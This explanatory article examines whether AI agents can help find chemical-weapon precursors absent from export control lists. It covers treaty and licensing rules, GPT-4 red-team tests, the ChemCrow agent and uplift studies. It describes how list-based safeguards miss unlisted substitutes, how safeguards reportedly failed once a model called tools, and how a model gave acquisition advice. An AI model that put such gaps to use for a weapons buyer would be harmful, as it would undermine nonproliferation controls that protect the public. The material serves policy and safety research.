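# AI-assisted search for unlisted chemical precursors and the limits of export controls

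## How export controls on chemicals work

AI-assisted search for unlisted precursors means using AI to find chemicals that could go into a chemical weapon but are not on the lists governments use to control trade. A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical, in this case a weapon agent. Many precursors are dual-use, meaning they also have legitimate uses, and companies sell them across borders as ordinary goods. Governments therefore publish control lists, and exporters need a licence to ship a listed item. Since 2023, when testers connected the language model GPT-4 to chemistry software, some experts have worried that AI could help a buyer find substitutes that are not on the lists.

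If a chemical is on a control list, an official must review a sale before it happens. Listing does not determine whether the chemical is legal, and governments can require a licence for unlisted chemicals too.

### Why governments license these chemicals and do not ban them

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but also protects trade in the substances that could be used to make them. Article VI (*Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives each member state the right to produce, acquire, transfer and use toxic chemicals and their precursors for permitted purposes. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, includes industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons among these purposes. Article VI also requires states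 to apply it in a way that avoids hampering their economic and technological development. A ban on a precursor with a large civilian market would mostly affect people who buy it for permitted purposes.

The treaty lists the chemicals subject to declaration and inspection in three schedules, based partly on the size of their civilian market. Under the guidelines in the *Annex on Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, Schedule 1 is for chemicals that pose a high risk and have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including some that have been used as weapons. States must directly restrict the production, transfer and use of Schedule 1 chemicals. For the other two schedules, they must give the OPCW data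 and access for inspectors, but trade continues.

A licence lets that trade continue too, while giving officials a chance to examine the buyer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) put authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, about 3% of European Union (EU) goods exports. Member states refused very little that year, recording 487 denials compared with 133,470 authorisations and notifications. These figures cover every kind of dual-use item, from nuclear equipment to encryption, not just chemicals. The low number of denials is also a poor measure of effectiveness, because it leaves out orders that exporters turned down themselves and those that buyers never placed.

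### One export, from order to customs

A chemical company in an EU country that receives an order from outside the Union must first classify the product, which means checking whether it matches an entry in the EU control list. That list combines the lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, with those of the other export control regimes. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires an authorisation to export any product that matches, even if the customer is reputable.

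The company then applies to the licensing authority of the country where it is established. It must identify the end user, the destination and the end use. An individual licence normally also requires an end-use statement, which declares what the recipient will do with the goods. The authority weighs its international commitments, any sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk of diversion to someone other than the declared user. It must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale to the same recipient. If one has, the two authorities consult, and the one that refused has ten working days to say whether it regards the sales as the same. The authority handling the application may still approve the export, but it must then explain its decision to the other governments.

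For chemicals, the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) add more specific questions. Officials should ask whether the stated use is appropriate, what role brokers and distributors play in the sale, whether anyone involved has a record of clandestine procurement, and whether the end user can store the item securely. Answering much of this requires judgement about people and companies as well as knowledge of the chemical.

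At the border, the exporter shows customs that it holds any authorisation it needs. It keeps its invoices, transport papers and details of the recipient for five years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's plain-language summary of the rules. Many shipments don't require an individual application. Of the 2024 total, 89,388 fell under EU general authorisations, which any exporter may use for certain items and destinations if it meets the conditions.

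If a product matches no entry on the control list, the company can normally export it without a license, unless the buyer or the intended use makes one necessary. The wording of the entries therefore largely determines which exports need a license.

### Naming chemicals or describing families

The Australia Group's precursor list names individual chemicals. EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, counted over 60 of them, but that count is now out of date because the EU's 2024 update added precursors, following decisions the export control regimes took in 2023. A trader or customs officer can check whether a product is listed by comparing its name, or the registry number that identifies a single substance, with the entries. The check doesn't require a chemistry degree, and software can also do it.

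The drawback of this design is that the list covers only the chemicals in its entries. To add another chemical, officials have to make a case for it, get other governments to agree and then change national law. Traders have to keep up with each revision. The list is also public, so someone looking for a weapon precursor can read it as easily as an honest exporter can.

The Convention's schedules list some chemicals by name and others by family. A family entry defines a shared chemical structure and the parts of it that may vary. The OPCW explains in a guide to the schedules that this gives broader control without listing every substance individually. One entry can cover a chemical that no company has ever sold, and officials do not have to reopen the list each time somebody makes a new member of the family.

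When a control covers a family of chemicals, a company has to understand the structure of its product well enough to compare it with the family's description, and the name on the invoice may not help. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Program* (2006) gave firms a five-step method for deciding whether the treaty's rules apply to a chemical. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, identifies six Schedule 2 entries as families and refers companies to separate explanations, a list of common examples and frequently asked questions. A broad description may also cover substances that nobody would want for a weapon, and their makers still have to do the paperwork.

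According to the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference handbook includes 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. Some had no registry number, so the OPCW had to create its own identifiers for them. The total shows that a short set of entries can cover many chemicals when some entries describe families. It is not directly comparable with the Australia Group's list, because it includes toxic chemicals as well as precursors and leaves out any family member that no state has declared.

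Each design seems to suit its main users. Chemical plant operators file most of the declarations under the Convention, and they generally know the structure of what they make. An export list also has to work for freight workers and customs officers, who see only a drum with a name and a number. Moving the Australia Group's list towards families of chemicals would cover more of them, but people who know little chemistry would have to make harder decisions.

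### Control without a listing

The Convention's ban on chemical weapons also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules. Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this definition by purpose the general purpose criterion. The treaty defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method. The definitions of "toxic chemical" and "precursor" mention the schedules only as lists of chemicals identified for verification, meaning declarations and inspections.

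An unlisted chemical already counts as a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention if someone acquires it to make a weapon agent, while an identical shipment to a paint manufacturer does not. Quantity also matters, since an order for an industrial volume is inconsistent with a claim of small research use. Article VI obliges each state to ensure that all toxic chemicals and precursors on its territory serve only permitted purposes, which the OPCW describes as "a very broad obligation".

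That obligation falls on governments, which need their own controls to stop shipments. For exports, they rely on catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when someone knows or suspects that it is going to a weapons programme. The Australia Group's guidelines commit participating governments to two such rules. An exporter needs an authorisation once its government has told it that an unlisted item may be for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows this must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

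Article 4 of the EU regulation contains both rules and lets member states add a third, which requires an exporter to get a licence even if it has only grounds for suspicion. Luxembourg and Hungary are among those that have added it, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The United Kingdom kept the older EU text, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), after leaving the Union, and its Secretary of State informs the exporter.

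The American rule places more responsibility on the exporter. *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), bars a company from exporting any item subject to the regulations without a licence if it knows that the item is for chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS defines knowledge to include "reason to know", which is wider than positive knowledge. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence, but the rule still applies to companies that have not been told. Officials must refuse any export that they conclude would make a material contribution to such weapons.

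Catch-all licensing is used in practice. "Other/non-listed items" made up 8% of the value of the EU's individual and general authorisations in 2024, although that category is mixed and does not separate out chemicals. But catch-all controls depend on information. A listed chemical needs a licence application whether or not anyone is suspicious, while an unlisted one needs an application only if the exporter or a government has noticed something suspicious about the buyer. A substitute found with AI would therefore still fall under the Convention's ban and the catch-all rules, but it would avoid the routine check that a listing brings.

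### The Australia Group and its 2026 statement on AI

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war found that precursors and equipment had come from several Western states. It started with 15 countries and now has 42, plus the European Union. The Group is not based on a treaty. Participants agree on common lists and guidelines and put them into their own law. Each government does its own enforcement and keeps what the guidelines call its "sole and sovereign judgment" over a transfer. To avoid undercutting one another on listed items, participants promise to consult any government that has refused an export before approving an essentially identical one.

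Participants change the lists by consensus. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), licensing and policy officials settle most changes in an Implementation Meeting, usually without going back to the annual plenary. Between meetings they sometimes use a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. The Group publishes the factors it considers when adding, changing or removing an entry, and revised them in 2024.

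Countries outside the Group also use its lists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to have effective export controls, and Brockmann reports that most countries that have built such systems since then use some version of the lists. However, the UN General Assembly has adopted three resolutions tabled by China on the peaceful use of technology, which many states understood as criticism of the export control regimes. Any proposal to lengthen the lists will meet the same complaint, that rich countries are restricting other countries' access to ordinary industrial goods.

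The other common criticism is slowness. The Australia Group (2025) calls itself "agile and responsive", but outside observers point out that it meets at most twice a year and needs consensus. Brockmann notes that it has had no major reform in ten years, but also finds that it has been the most consistent of the regimes at agreeing list changes. National law adds further delay. The EU changes that reflected the regimes' 2023 decisions entered into force on 8 November 2024, more than ten months after that year ended.

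The Australia Group has been discussing AI since at least June 2024, when the Chair's statement listed it among the technologies under discussion, along with synthetic chemistry, DNA synthesis and automation (Australia Group, 2024). In the statement issued after the Paris plenary of 8 to 12 June 2026, the Chair gave AI one sentence, reporting that participants had discussed emerging technology including AI and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). The Chair announced no measure on AI and did not mention precursor search. Participants also updated the control lists "in response to the changing threat landscape", but the Chair did not link any change to AI. Such a short mention is weak evidence of what governments think, because the Group's substantive work is confidential and, as Brockmann observes, much of the Chair's statement repeats standard wording from year to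 year.

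## The 2023 tests and the case for concern

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, along with a long document on its risks. Starting in August 2022, the company had recruited more than 50 outside experts, including some in chemistry, for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it do harm. The worry about unlisted precursors comes largely from a single chemistry test.

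### A test with a leukaemia drug

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* briefly describes a test in which a red teamer connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and a commercial catalogue. This made it a tool-using agent, meaning a language model that can call other software to search, calculate or act. The agent started from a harmless leukaemia drug and found similar compounds that were on sale.

The tester then tried to buy one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a residential one. The compound reached the tester's home anyway, and OpenAI could not establish why. The supplier may have known that the tester worked at a university, or someone may have mishandled the parcel. OpenAI concluded that buyers sometimes meet some friction, and that measuring it would take further work across suppliers and countries.

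OpenAI also wrote that testers could repeat the method to find "alternatives to dangerous compounds". This is a reasonable inference from the drug example, since a catalogue search works in much the same way whatever the starting chemical. But the published test did not begin with a controlled precursor, so it does not show whether the agent would have found a workable substitute for one. Replacing a precursor is also a different chemical problem, because a chemist must be able to get the same product from the substitute, whereas alternative drugs need only have similar effects in the body.

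The test provides even less evidence about export controls. OpenAI reported no licence application or customs check. The supplier asked for an institutional address as its own precaution.

OpenAI ran the published example on an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards, and it acknowledged choosing its examples to illustrate particular risks. One chosen success can show that something is possible, but not how often the agent would fail.

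### Time saved and wrong answers

Other red teamers studied whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They compared it with ordinary search engines on a set of questions. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought the main risk was that the model could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. The company expected people without scientific training to benefit most.

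The findings about buying matter more for export controls. Red teamers found that the model could give useful feedback on a user's plan for acquiring materials. It also produced useful information about equipment, premises and companies, including companies more likely to break US export restrictions. If AI helps buyers find such companies, controls become weaker even for listed chemicals.

GPT-4 was also unreliable. Many of its answers were too vague or impractical to use, and some contained errors that could have delayed a weapons project. Longer answers were more likely to be inaccurate, and GPT-4 tended to do poorly when asked for multi-step instructions. Its wrong answers often looked convincing, a particular problem for users who cannot check them. OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to obtain a weapon.

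It is hard to know how much weight to give these results because OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the average time saved or the share of wrong answers. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that none of the testers the magazine contacted would give details of the specific tests. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with this part of the work, said the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the details.

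The study also did not measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The comparison with search engines comes closest, but the people searching were experts, and their gains may not carry over to the untrained users OpenAI was most concerned about. A novice might spend weeks on a bad answer that an expert can discard in seconds, or might gain more than the expert did because they started out knowing less.

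### Andrew White's nerve agent

*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), published in the *Financial Times* a month after GPT-4's release, reported a more alarming result. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester and one of the red teamers, said he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He had connected the model to sources including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it also found a place to have the compound made. White expected such systems to help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but he also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

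This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own document, which states that red teamers "could not successfully compel the model to engineer new biochemical substances".

Both statements could be true. White was using extra tools, while OpenAI's sentence comes from a passage about the model's own abilities. OpenAI covered the tool test separately. OpenAI may not have counted a nerve agent as a biochemical substance. It may also have used "engineer" to mean more than proposing a structure, and Murgia did not report that anyone had made or tested White's compound. Neither OpenAI nor Murgia explained the difference. Gaulkin could not tell whether the weapons testers had access to the kind of add-ons White described.

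White's later recollections give some support to the explanation about tools, but do not settle the matter. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*), he said that GPT-4's answers about nerve agents spooked him at first because they looked so convincing. Then he drew the structures, followed the atoms through each step and found that the model had made the chemistry up. For about two months he thought the worry was unfounded. He changed his mind late in 2022, after he began attaching tools to the model. He also recalled that the safeguards OpenAI was developing at the time had no effect once the model was calling tools.

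According to Murgia, the red team's findings allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the public version. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that it had reduced the risks in many of the areas the testers identified but that "many risks still remain".

### ChemCrow and its safety check

White's work with tools led to ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that he built with researchers in Switzerland and the United States. The team connected GPT-4 to 18 tools and tried it on 14 tasks. The system is now dated, but *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gave outsiders far more detail than OpenAI had. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a journal version the next year (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024).

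ChemCrow works in a loop until it has an answer. GPT-4 considers the task, chooses a tool and sends it a request. The program runs the tool and returns the result, which GPT-4 uses to choose the next step. The agent used a robotic laboratory run by IBM to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts. When the laboratory's software rejected a procedure, ChemCrow revised it until it was valid, which a person would otherwise have had to do.

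Expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, sound reasoning and completion of the task. They preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone, except on easier tasks where GPT-4 could rely on what it had memorised. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives their scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. When Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers instead, it rated its own higher because they were fluent and seemed complete. A person who knows little chemistry could easily make the same mistake.

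For precursors, the important result is that tools corrected much of what had made GPT-4 unreliable. The red teamers had found vague answers and factual errors, and White had found made-up chemistry. ChemCrow took its facts from databases and specialist software, so it depended less on the model's memory. A model's failures when working alone are therefore a poor guide to what it can do with good software.

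The study still has clear limits. It used only fourteen tasks, and the researchers acknowledged that their choice of tasks may have introduced bias. They also warned that individual results were difficult to reproduce because they had little control over the model, which OpenAI ran. They wrote that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts, but they did not test it with any. The graders only compared written answers.

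The researchers knew that others could misuse ChemCrow, and they built in a check. When a user asks it to plan or carry out a synthesis, the program looks for the target chemical in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and on the Australia Group's precursor list. If it finds a match, it stops. A similar check covers explosives.

Such a check is easy to run and consistent, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It also gives software developers a standard that governments have already agreed. But it will not recognise an unlisted substitute, and when governments add a chemical to the lists, the check misses it until developers update their copy. The check also does not cover the user's identity or purpose, on which the Convention's general ban and the catch-all rules depend. ChemCrow therefore had a safeguard against requests for known weapons chemicals, but much less protection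 against the searches for unlisted substitutes that worry export control officials.

Governments took notice quickly. The notes to Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a 2026 podcast interview with White, describe a "storm of anxiety" about chemical and biological weapons after ChemCrow's release, and a White House briefing at which the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the paper to the president. Rose-Hulman, White's undergraduate college, reports that his red teaming also led to meetings with the National Security Council and foreign governments. These meetings indicate how seriously officials took the possibility, but they provide no evidence about the risk beyond what the tests had measured.

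### Agents that join the steps

There is a case for serious concern even if AI does not invent a new weapon. Finding a replacement for a controlled precursor has traditionally required knowledge of the chemistry, what the control lists cover, and which companies sell what. A state weapons programme can employ specialists in all three areas, but a small group usually can't, and each specialist it approaches might refuse to help or report it.

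An agent can combine much of this work. The GPT-4 test went from a chemical idea to a purchase in one process, and ChemCrow went from a written request to a finished compound. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told Gaulkin as early as March 2023 that connecting ChatGPT to the internet could lead to "live shopping lists for weapons".

The fullest official assessment of the risk is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A temporary group of 15 experts from 14 member states wrote it. They came from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, universities and industry, met during 2025 and agreed their findings by consensus. They wrote that in the past, anyone trying to make a chemical weapon illicitly needed precursors, equipment, a supply chain and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists gain from solving problems in the laboratory. The group found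 that AI planning tools can now lower the technical barriers to working out how to make a chemical and reduce the time it takes.

The group paid particular attention to agents, noting that they can now coordinate several stages of design and evaluation, pursue a broad goal over a long period and explore many approaches in parallel with little human guidance. Persistence matters in a search for substitutes because most candidates will presumably be useless, and an agent can keep checking them without tiring and at lower cost than a human expert.

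The experts also looked at laboratories that carry out experiments on instructions sent over the internet. They cited a study by RAND, a US research organisation, that identified 15 organisations offering such services. Someone who combined AI planning with remote laboratories could in principle have a complex chemical designed and made without handling any precursors. The group concluded that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment "may provide only a partial picture". Remote laboratories are a different problem from unlisted substitutes, but they also weaken export controls, which work by examining a sale between an identifiable buyer and seller.

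The group wrote that thousands of chemicals related to known weapon agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It accepted that AI could help reveal blind spots in the Convention's schedules, and it recommended that the OPCW use such tools defensively. These OPCW advisers were writing mainly about the schedules, not export lists, but their view that AI can search beyond what the lists cover supports the main premise of the concern.

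The experts also pointed to an earlier experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), who adapted a commercial drug-discovery model and used it to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known weapon agents. This too is only indirect evidence about precursors, because the researchers were exploring possible weapon agents, not the ingredients for making them. A prediction of toxicity also does not show whether a molecule is practical to make.

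Governments revise their lists slowly, while an agent can repeat a search whenever a list, a catalogue or a model changes, which makes these concerns more serious. Even if officials respond well to each substitute they learn about, an agent may always have found another by then. Entries that cover whole families of chemicals reduce this disadvantage.

Catch-all rules reduce it too, but only when someone has grounds for suspicion. An unlisted substitute is likely to be an ordinary industrial product with many honest buyers, so the order itself may not look unusual to an exporter. GPT-4 also gave useful feedback on acquisition plans. The strongest version of the concern is therefore that AI could help a buyer both choose a chemical that needs no routine licence and purchase it without giving anyone a reason to require one.

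Most of the OPCW group's findings are about what could happen. The group drew on expert presentations and published research, and noted that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings. It also warned that misuse can be accidental, for example when a user with too little expertise relies on an automated answer. It did not measure how much AI would help an untrained person who wanted a weapon.

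The tests from 2022 and 2023 may also understate what newer systems can do. White helped OpenAI test o1, a later model, before its release in 2024. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it got "pretty far" on some ambitious chemistry tasks but got stuck on a few key steps, and he expected the next release to manage this kind of planning. He also thought that a model able to keep accurate count of atoms and electrons might no longer need specialist tools to guide it. If he was right, safeguards built into chemistry tools, as ChemCrow's were, will become less effective as models rely less on those tools.

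On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons. According to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*, which cites Reuters, she said MI6 was examining how states and rogue actors were already using and abusing AI, and she called on developers to allow outside testing. She may know of cases she cannot discuss, but the reported remarks include no example involving chemical weapons and do not mention precursors or export controls. They are therefore better evidence of official concern than of whether anyone has used AI to find a substitute precursor.

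## The case that information is not the main barrier

Several of the specialists Gaulkin interviewed in March 2023 were much less worried. They accepted that GPT-4 could find and organise information, but they doubted that a lack of information is the main barrier to making chemical weapons.

### Three sceptics in 2023

Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was one of OpenAI's red teamers. She told Gaulkin she spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly using a version without the safety features, to see whether it was much more dangerous than Google. She found the procedural detail in its answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming. In her view, the model by itself would not "dramatically allow individuals to circumvent export controls".

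Kahn addressed export controls directly, but she was giving an informed opinion, since her own tests were about disinformation, hacking and the poisoning of military data. She also limited her remark to the model on its own, and said that people should keep asking about proliferation in case the technology changed significantly or someone connected it to other systems. OpenAI's drug test had already connected the model to other systems, so her opinion does not cover the case that worries people most about precursors.

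John Burden, a research associate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, questioned whether "the doing-the-research bit is the biggest roadblock" to getting a weapon. He did not expect GPT-4 to make malicious people more likely to act, and was more concerned that it could shorten their research. His doubt applied only to this route to harm. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, and saw a bigger danger in a state or other bad actor using AI directly to design harmful compounds.

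OpenAI's published account described information as only one of the "ingredients" of a successful weapons effort. Yong-Bee Lim, then at the Council on Strategic Risks, a US think tank, welcomed that description. Lim saw little sign that GPT-4 could take someone from acquiring materials through the later steps of developing a weapon and finding a way to distribute it. On this view, a buyer who obtains a precursor still has most of the work ahead.

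All three were talking about a model far less capable than today's, so their views of what it could do are now weak evidence about what current models can do. Their point about weapons is less dated, because a more capable model does not remove the need for materials, a workplace and someone competent to use them.

### What a better search leaves undone

A chemical weapons project needs materials, suitable equipment, practical skill and enough secrecy to finish the work. Finding a possible substitute precursor helps with part of the first requirement. The buyer still has to persuade a company to sell it, and someone has to work safely with dangerous chemicals without attracting attention. If any one of these requirements cannot be met, the project fails, however good the search was.

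Practical skill is central to the argument because much of it is tacit knowledge, which a written answer may not convey. Ian Stewart, who had warned in 2023 about "live shopping lists", discussed this problem in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He called tacit knowledge an essential barrier in many cases for a novice attempting a complex task. He left open whether language models could hold and pass on such knowledge, and said the question needed much more work.

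Stewart separated five kinds of help a model might give: outlining a production process, solving technical problems, writing simulation code, designing parts and sending designs to a manufacturer. He thought an outline would add little, because the information was probably already in books and on the web, and he thought restricting it would usually be disproportionate. He was more concerned about technical problem-solving, where a user describes what has gone wrong and asks for a diagnosis. Governments already control technical assistance for weapons and dual-use technology, so a company whose model gives such help to foreign nationals might be breaking export law.

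A search for unlisted precursors only partly fits Stewart's first category, although he included identifying materials there. The facts may all be public, but a textbook does not combine them for a particular buyer. Such a search could also make materials easier to get, and the sceptics count materials as a separate barrier from information. Their argument is therefore less persuasive about precursor searches than about a chatbot that explains textbook chemistry. However, a substitute that is easier to buy may require more laboratory skill than the listed chemical it replaces.

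Recent tests partly support the sceptics on laboratory skill. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests published in August, combined basic questions about small molecules with questions based on private experimental data. Leading models did reasonably well on the basic questions but struggled to predict reaction outcomes and choose catalysts, as chemists must do in a real laboratory. The models were current, so the result is not outdated. But they had to answer without examples or feedback, while a chemist using one can try something, see what happens and ask again.

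Biologists have had a similar debate. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* quotes the US National Academies' conclusion that AI-enabled biological tools do not necessarily lower the barriers between a digital design and a physical product.

### Why a smaller barrier can still matter

The main reply to the sceptics is that removing one obstacle can increase the danger even if other obstacles are larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of finding a usable chemical and then a 2% chance of managing everything else, so its overall chance of success is 1%. A perfect search would double that to 2% without making any later step easier. If the group had no chance of managing the rest, a perfect search would not change the risk.

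Much of the disagreement depends on whether the people in question would find the later steps very difficult or practically impossible. A state programme with trained chemists can probably manage them, but it has the least need for help with a search. An untrained individual needs the most help and is the most likely to fail at the later steps. AI search probably matters most to people with some chemical training but no specialist in procurement or export controls.

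OpenAI's testers saved several hours on some research tasks, which is little in a project that takes months in a laboratory. The time saved would matter more if the search had to be repeated many times, or if the person would otherwise have given up. Needing fewer specialists may matter more than saving time, because it also makes a project easier to keep secret, and the sceptics treat secrecy as a separate obstacle.

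Others argue that the sceptics overrate tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warned in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes acquire practical skill, but it is a single success and involved an explosive rather than a chemical weapon agent. It also happened years before GPT-4, so it does not show how much difference AI would have made.

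### Models without safeguards

Stewart's larger concern in 2023 was that other developers would release language models without the safeguards OpenAI was adding. Burden shared this concern and told Gaulkin that "all bets are off" if a version of GPT-4 without safety limits became public, because people could then train it further on specialist chemistry.

By 2024 Stewart was particularly concerned about open-source models. Their developers were not releasing filters to check the models' output, and even if they did, anyone building on a model could leave the filter out. He also warned that the weaknesses then limiting misuse, such as made-up answers and a lack of specialist knowledge, might disappear quickly.

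Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also affect how companies judge their own products. The developer of Beam, a language model, concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the model's contribution to biological weapons capability was immaterial compared with what open-weight models already offered. This is a reasonable way to assess one release, but each stronger open model makes the comparison easier to pass. A series of releases could therefore each look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

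The sceptics' main argument still applies to models without safeguards. Even a model that answers every question cannot supply a laboratory or the experience to use one.

### Later views

Kahn, who became a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has since addressed the issue with Michael Horowitz in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They wrote that the risk of AI giving unskilled people weapons knowledge should be taken seriously, but that it is still uncertain whether the risk is real or hypothetical. They also described AI as one of several things that can make it easier for countries to acquire such weapons, along with having more physics PhDs. This position is more cautious than Kahn's earlier comment to Gaulkin that GPT-4 was not "that scary", but it still does not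 treat AI as the deciding factor. The article mainly argues against governing AI like nuclear technology and does not discuss chemical precursors.

Lim later moved to the Federation of American Scientists and wrote a background paper for a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. The paper appears in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Lim described rapid progress in AI, including models that matched or exceeded PhD-level scientists on a virology test. Lim also reported that experts remained divided, with some seeing biological weapons as inevitable, some seeing major barriers to developing them, and others combining the two views.

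The meeting's overall findings are close to what Lim said in 2023. Several participants stressed that uplift depends on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge as well as information. The report advises policymakers not to assume that impressive answers lead to real capability, or that today's obstacles will last. One participant noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models made in 2022. Anyone who still relies on the 2023 interviews faces the same delay.

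### DualChem's test of the dispute

Newer evidence on chemistry comes from DualChem, a set of 600 test questions that the AI company Scale AI announced on 28 October 2026. Scale developed it under a research agreement with a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and government specialists helped decide its scope. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemistry experts wrote the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The subjects include molecular design, synthesis, purification and validation. A legitimate researcher might ask any of these questions, but the answers could also help someone cause harm.

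Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it.

On a test of 100 such questions, that would mean 32 correct answers without AI and 48 with it. This is a gain of 16 percentage points, or a 50 percent increase in correct answers. The person would still get 52 answers wrong, down from 68.

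This is evidence that AI helps people who already know some chemistry, but it is harder to say how much it adds to what they could find elsewhere. Sehwag does not state whether participants working without AI could use a search engine, the comparison Kahn had in mind when she asked whether GPT-4 was more dangerous than Google. If those participants could not, some of the 16-point gain may come from being able to look things up at all. The announcement also omits how many people took part, how Scale assigned them to the two conditions and how uncertain the scores are. If the group was small, the true gain could be well above or below 16 points.

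*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer comparison, giving some novices access to language models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). DualChem's equivalent ratio is 1.5, but the two are not directly comparable, partly because a low starting score inflates a ratio. For example, someone who improves from 5% to 20% becomes four times as accurate by gaining only 15 points.

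In both studies, people seem to have got less from AI than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. DualChem's participants scored 48% with AI help, about the same as the average model alone and well below the best model. They may have used a weaker model, asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. If people learn to use these systems better, the gain from AI help could grow even without a new model.

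### What the scores leave out

DualChem's participants answered questions. They did not have to find a seller, explain an order, pay for anything, apply for an export licence or deal with customs, so their scores do not show whether AI makes purchasing easier. The subjects Sehwag lists all concern laboratory chemistry and do not include checking a product against a control list or looking for an unlisted substitute.

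Some questions were about synthesis and purification, but answering them correctly is different from carrying out an experiment successfully. Accuracy also matters more in a long project than in a test. If a task depended on five separate answers, each with a 48% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right at the first attempt would be about 2.5%. At 32% each, it would be about 0.3%. AI would make success more than seven times as likely, but the person would still usually fail. In a real project, unlike in this calculation, people can check their work and try again, but that also depends on practical skill.

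The test, which found a 16-point gain among chemistry graduates, also could not measure how many people want a chemical weapon or whether having AI would lead any of them to try.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, recommends that evaluators of dangerous capabilities specify who the user is, what that person already has, which bottleneck the model eases, and how much the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved. DualChem meets part of this standard, since it tested a defined group and measured their accuracy with and without help. It did not measure concealment, or whether knowledge was the bottleneck for that group.

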